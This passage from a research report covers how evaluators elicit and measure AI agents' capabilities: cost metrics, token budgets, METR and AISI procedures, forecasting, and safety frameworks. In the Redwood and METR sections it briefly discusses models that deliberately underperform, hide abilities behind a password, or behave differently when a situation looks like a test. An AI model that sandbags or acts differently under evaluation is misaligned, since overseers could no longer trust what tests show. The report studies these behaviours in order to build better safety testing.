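| Expenditure at fixed score | 50% | $10 | $100 | A |
| | 80% | Never reached | $3,162 | B |
| Expenditure-adjusted score | A point is worth $10 | 52 | 40 | A |
| | A point is worth $1,000 | 60 | 80 | B |
| Expenditure horizon | Human expert as above | $1,000 | $3,162 | B |
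| | Human expert ten times cheaper | $100 | $32 | A |
| Cost-of-pass | $1 per attempt | $2.50 | $10 | A |
| | $1,000 per attempt | $1,667 | $1,429 | B |

Five of the six metrics can favour either model, depending on the setting. The sixth, the score at the plateau, always favours Model B because it doesn't account for the $10,000 per task that Model B needs to reach 90%. The plateau score is also undefined if a curve never flattens.

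The expenditure-adjusted score makes the user's priorities explicit, but someone has to decide what a point is worth. That value may not be constant. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

The expenditure horizon compares agents with a familiar alternative, but it can be unstable. Suppose a better prompt adds 5 points to Model B's score at every budget. If the human expert's score rises 20 points more than Model B's with each tenfold increase in spending, the prompt multiplies the horizon by 1.8. If the expert's score rises only 5 points more, the same prompt multiplies the horizon by 10. If agents did at least as well as people at every budget, there would be no finite horizon.

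METR tried the metric on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder reported that the best agents' horizons were in the low thousands of dollars, compared with a total of about $250,000 of human effort on the project. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so later models may do considerably better.

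Cost-of-pass suits tasks where failed attempts can be repeated and successes are easy to recognise. It can mislead if an evaluator calculates it from a benchmark average. If Model A always solves 40% of the tasks for $1 each and never solves the rest, its cost-of-pass is $1 on the first group and infinite on the second, so the $2.50 in the table is wrong for both. Erol and colleagues avoid this by calculating the cost for each problem separately and using the cost of a human expert wherever that is lower. By this measure, in tests of models from 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small model Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit addition, but less than a fifth as much on competition mathematics. Majority voting rarely improved accuracy enough to justify its cost.

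METR's note generally avoids recommending one metric over another, and the right choice depends on the decision. A company with many routine tasks and an automatic check might use cost-of-pass. An evaluator worried about a well-funded attacker should look at the score at the attacker's likely budget, where Model B may be the more dangerous model even though it looks weak in a $10 test. Publishing the whole curve would let both find the number they need.

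### Do language models weigh costs?

The theory of costly computation assumes an agent that weighs the cost of thinking, but a language model may use tokens in whatever way its training rewarded. The argument about price cuts still holds, because the user can weigh the costs when setting the budget. But when a model stops early or declines a task, an evaluator can interpret this as a decision that more work wasn't worthwhile only if the model makes such decisions.

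Much of the evidence suggests that current models do this poorly. Sun and colleagues concluded from the extra computation used on easy tasks, described earlier, that a higher effort setting acts more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget the model adjusts to the difficulty of the task. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the effort setting made little difference to how much two models wrote, and training seemed to determine how they divided their reasoning among problems. Zavidnyi and colleagues and *BudgetThinker* (2025) both report that models not trained to follow stated token limits tend to follow them poorly.

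*GIM* (2026) found that token use grew roughly exponentially with problem difficulty for essentially every model it tested. But a model that keeps working until it has an answer would show the same pattern. An agent that weighed computation against its chance of success should also give up quickly on problems it has little hope of solving. The reasoning models in Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiments reduced their thinking as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, though this could have been a flaw in the models rather than a sensible way to save computation.

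In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) argue that models learn to save computation without any reward for doing so. In their task, a model had to find which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. It could test the pairs one by one, or go through the evidence and rule out pairs as it went. Models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mostly tested pairs when there were few variables and switched to ruling them out when there were many. They switched less often when the rule connecting the variables made it hard to rule out many pairs at once.

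This shows that the models adapt to the structure of a problem. It is weaker evidence that they weigh accuracy against token use, because Hu and colleagues never varied the penalty for using tokens or the reward for a right answer. The models may also have learned from human writing which method suits which problem. A more direct test would deduct a stated number of points per thousand tokens, increase the deduction, and check whether the model cuts the reasoning that helps it least.

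Developers can train models to take a token budget into account. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that gives an agent its remaining token count after every step and has it estimate how many tokens the next step will take. Such training could save users money, but it would also make failures harder to interpret. When a model that ignores its token use stops early, the cause is probably a limitation or a habit from training, whereas a model that has learned to save tokens may have stopped because it judged that the task was not worth them.

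## How can evaluators estimate performance they did not observe?

No evaluator can try every tool, prompt and budget that users might, so every estimate must rely partly on inference. Evaluators can judge which failures someone could easily fix, extend a rising performance curve to budgets they haven't tested, and leave a safety margin for improvements they haven't thought of. The few published checks on these methods have had mixed results.

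### METR's procedure of 2024

METR's guidelines of March 2024 aim to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of elicitation, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best available scaffold. At a minimum, the model can reason in text, run commands and cope with tasks too long for its context window. If several versions exist, the evaluator uses the one that scores highest.
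2. The evaluator runs the model on a development set of tasks, looks for the main causes of failure and tries to remove them. This work ends when no easily fixable faults remain and the evaluator has dealt with either all the major causes of failure or the five most important ones.
3. The evaluator runs the model on a separate test set, reads every run that fell short of the best score and writes down why it did.
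4. The evaluator corrects some kinds of test failure and lets the others stand.
5. The evaluator reports the score and any warning signs, and declares that the safety margin is large enough.

The fourth step depends on how easily someone could fix the failure. METR calls a failure spurious if it has a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, the scaffold may have cut off the instructions by mistake, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds, a behavior that a little fine-tuning would change. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix could do harm elsewhere.

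Running out of tokens can be a spurious failure, a real failure or a trade-off. It is spurious if the evaluator set the wrong limit, or if the model knowingly chose a method too slow for its budget. It is real if the model misjudges how many tokens its methods need, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low. It is a trade-off if the model runs out because it checks every step carefully, since a model told to check less might make more mistakes on other tasks.

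The evaluator must correct every spurious failure in the test set by repairing the fault and rerunning the task, patching the mistake and letting the model continue, or counting the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. The evaluator may either patch trade-offs in the test set too or work on them only with the development set.

These choices can change the result substantially. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 test tasks and fails 12 for spurious reasons, 40 for real reasons and 18 because of trade-offs. If the evaluator counts the spurious failures as successes, the score is 42%. If the evaluator repairs them and runs the tasks again, other mistakes may appear, and the model might pass only six of the 12, for a score of 36%. Patching the trade-offs as well could raise the score to as much as 60%.

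METR tried to limit this discretion. To count as spurious, a model's mistake should recur in the same direction, and an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct it. An outside reviewer can check the sorting by reading the transcripts. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean that the evaluator has tuned the system to particular tasks. If the total score falls after the evaluator excludes or reruns some runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a familiar model, or on a "password-locked" one, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

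The final declaration is a prediction that no other team could easily do much better. METR proposed testing it by asking another team to try to do much better, and by comparing the projected performance with what agents later achieve. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the types of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

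### What METR has done since

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) comes close to the test by another team, because it compared METR's default scaffolds with the commercial coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better with the commercial agents, even though one of METR's scaffolds does little more than let the model act, show it the result and repeat. This is good evidence that METR had not missed an easy improvement on its own tasks. The finding doesn't carry over to other benchmarks, since Opus 4.5 did far better with Claude Code on CORE-Bench.

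METR has also based safety judgements on trends across models. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it made an aggressive projection of how time horizons would grow over the next six months. It also examined the model's reasoning and relied on what OpenAI told it about elicitation and affordances. METR concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose a low risk of the kinds it was studying, but it could not rule out a sharp break in the trend.

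Such breaks do occur. AISI had been tracking time horizons on hacking tasks with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, and reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed the trend. It could not yet tell whether progress had sped up or these two models were exceptions. Either way, a safety margin based on the old trend would have been too small for these two models on these tasks.

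### Separating tuning from the final test

AISI's July 2025 protocol covers the design of elicitation experiments more than individual failures, though it also includes fixing egregious ones. Researchers choose a baseline to measure how much a technique adds, and run a small pilot before the main experiment. They also keep test data from leaking into the tuning, and report both the techniques that worked and those that did not. AISI introduced the protocol because methods differed between its teams and results from one model or task often did not transfer to others.

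NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, gives more detailed advice on splitting the tasks. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls reusing the tuning tasks for the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

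The split makes the score less biased but less precise. With 100 tasks, the final set might contain 25. If the model solves about half of them in a single run each, the standard error is 10 percentage points, too large to reveal most of the gains from better prompts or scaffolds. On the 12 FrontierMath problems that McFadyen and colleagues used, the final set would contain three. NAAIMES describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. The document is mainly about tests without agents, for which large question sets are easier to find.

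### Extrapolating from cheaper runs

In 2026 AISI began testing leading models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. In addition, it is developing methods to forecast performance at high budgets from runs at lower ones, though it lists whether such forecasts can work as an open question.

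The simplest method is to extend a straight line. Suppose a model scores 20% with 1 million tokens per task and 32% with 10 million, a gain of 12 points for a tenfold increase. If the score keeps rising with the logarithm of the budget b, then

forecast score = 20 + 12 × log₁₀(b / 1 million).

The table compares this forecast with what would happen if the model stopped improving at 20 million tokens.

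| Token budget | Straight-line forecast | Plateau at 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% (measured) | 20% (measured) |
| 10 million | 32% (measured) | 32% (measured) |
| 20 million | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| 100 million | 44% | 35.6% |
| 1 billion | 56% | 35.6% |

The two columns fit the measurements equally well, and the usual error bars don't capture this uncertainty. If the two measured scores come from separate runs and each has a standard error of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the forecast at 100 million tokens runs from about 37% to 51%. The plateau score of 35.6% lies outside it because the interval accounts for random error in the measured scores but not for the possibility that the trend isn't a straight line.

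If a developer had promised extra safeguards at 40%, the model would reach this threshold with about 46 million tokens under the straight-line forecast, but never under the plateau forecast. Evaluators can also use the straight line to set a safety margin. If the test stopped at 10 million tokens and the attacker of concern could use 100 million, the margin for tokens alone should be 12 points, and larger if the attacker also has better tools. A model that scored 32% would then count as over the threshold. Being this cautious when nobody has tested the larger budget may lead to unnecessary safeguards.

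Curves on real tasks can also level off. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on two simulated attacks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, by up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no observed plateau. But McFadyen and colleagues later found that the performance of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did level off on one of these attacks, The Last Ones.

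Forecasts can also be too low. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a straight line fitted to the number of completed attacks at smaller budgets would have predicted zero at any budget. Evaluators can extrapolate from the number of completed steps instead. They can also check the forecast by running a small sample of tasks at the large budget.

The token budget that uses the fewest tokens per success may be far below the one that brings out most of a model's ability. AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the average number of tokens used per success at several budgets and looking for the lowest point, beyond which longer runs mostly waste tokens. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Each success takes an average of at most 40 million tokens at the smaller budget, but more than 115 million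 at the larger one if failed runs use their whole budget. An evaluator who used the smaller budget because it takes fewer tokens per success would miss 25 percentage points of performance.

### Skilled users and changed behaviour

A test can underestimate a model because users are more skilful than the testers, or because the model behaves differently once people start using it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats these as separate problems that need separate arguments.

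For the first problem, it proposes "human-bounding" elicitation, in which testers stand in for people who might prompt, fine-tune or build scaffolds around the model. The estimate is sound if the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and time than all the lone terrorists who might plausibly misuse a model. They can't match everyone who works on openly available models, but they can use the methods that community publishes.

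The testers therefore need to repeat the evaluation as methods improve. A developer that still controls the model can respond to a worse result by adding safeguards or withdrawing access. Once anyone can download the weights, a test may reveal a danger that the developer can no longer remove.

"Generalization-bounding" elicitation deals with changes in the model's behaviour. Inputs during real use may bring out dangerous performance that the test did not. A model may have learned to avoid harmful tasks in situations that look like the test, or to imitate what a person would write even when it could find a better approach. In METR's research engineering tests, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts, so training an agent to copy human demonstrations might make it perform worse. A model may also underperform deliberately, which extra tools or tokens alone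 do not fix.

Fine-tuning on some dangerous tasks and testing on others can remove many of these habits, but not reliably. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, where the training may not correct the problem. The evaluator might then mistake the low score for a lack of ability.

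### Whose resources should the test match?

Some developers' safety frameworks say that tests should represent a realistic attacker. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy told testers to assume that someone might steal the model or bypass its safeguards, and to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. OpenAI's April 2025 framework aimed to approximate everything its assumed adversary could extract from the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses. Neither passage specified a budget in tokens or dollars, so two evaluators could follow the same policy with budgets that differ tenfold, which would change the score by 12 points in the example above.

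Stelling, Murray and colleagues rated 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, was 17%. A company that matched the best performer on every criterion in this area would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure of the four areas.

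All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Without a stated risk limit, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a safety margin is large enough. Vague thresholds may also weaken enforcement. California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but few actions clearly violate a vague commitment.

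These ratings cover far more than elicitation, so they are only indirect evidence about how well companies test their models. They also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since the industries it looks to as examples have had decades to develop their practices.

### What published studies report

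Academic papers rarely give readers enough information to estimate an elicitation gap. The September 2026 version of the audit *Frontier Lag* searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model screened the 112,303 results, mostly by title and abstract, and kept 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks. The full text of 4,766 papers was also available for analysis.

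One analysis compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time. It used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. This gap is between different models, whereas an elicitation gap is usually between results from the same model under different conditions. Both gaps apply when a reader takes such a paper as a guide to current AI.

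The size of the median gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the full texts said when the tests took place. For most papers, the auditors had to assume that testing happened 180 days before publication. The median rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a year. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a date, the median was 3.52, but authors who report dates may be more careful in other ways too, so the median for the whole literature could be higher. The evidence that papers tend to test outdated models is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how outdated those models are.

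Few papers reported the test conditions that affect elicitation. Among papers on models that can reason at length, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts stated whether reasoning was switched on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that can use tools reported on tool use. Of 3,052 papers, 36 disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Yet the auditors estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

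The auditors did not repeat any experiments with better models or settings, so none of this proves that the papers' conclusions are wrong. When they checked, they also did not find that papers with negative conclusions had tested models further behind the best available, which one might expect if outdated models were a major cause of pessimistic findings.

### The case for smaller tests

Large tests are expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs. These covered nine models and nine benchmarks, with one run per task. Running each task eight times to measure reliability would cost about $320,000. A single evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent must reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

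A test can be expensive because its scaffold is wasteful, so cost is a poor measure of how thorough the elicitation was. For example, on a set of web-browsing tasks, one system cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. The two used different models and scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't show what a larger budget would do for either.

Cost also depends heavily on the tasks. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, running each of the 71 hacking tasks in the study by McFadyen and colleagues five times would cost about $3,550 per model, which is little for a government institute or a large developer. A hundred runs like Epoch AI's $2,600 attempt to rebuild a program would cost $260,000.

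Time can be a tighter limit than money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limits. A tester with only days of access couldn't finish a 19-day run like Epoch AI's, whatever its budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay METR's measurements of new models or make it skip some releases.

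The most thorough elicitation can also be unsuited to a test's purpose. A company that wants to know how well a chatbot will serve its customers learns little from a test with expert prompts, no safeguards and 100 million tokens. A developer that treats that score as the ordinary risk could restrict a useful model because of attacks that very few people could afford. NAAIMES therefore defines elicitation as reaching the level of performance relevant to the purpose of the test, which is not always the highest possible.

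Fixed budgets are still useful for comparisons, since a newer model may otherwise appear better only because it received more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, not just at a single point. NAAIMES adds that graders should always apply the same standards to every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

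On benchmarks of fixed questions, researchers have cut computation by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best comparable method cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. That method keeps only the tasks that past agents solved 30% to 70% of the time. This is reasonable for ranking models but poorly suited to measuring an elicitation gap, because it removes the hardest tasks, where a larger budget may matter most.

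Evaluators can save more by extending only the runs that reached the limit. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench runs ended because they hit the token limit. An evaluator who had saved those runs could continue them with a higher limit. Hugging Face also recommends publishing complete records in a shared format so that different groups don't pay to repeat the same tests.
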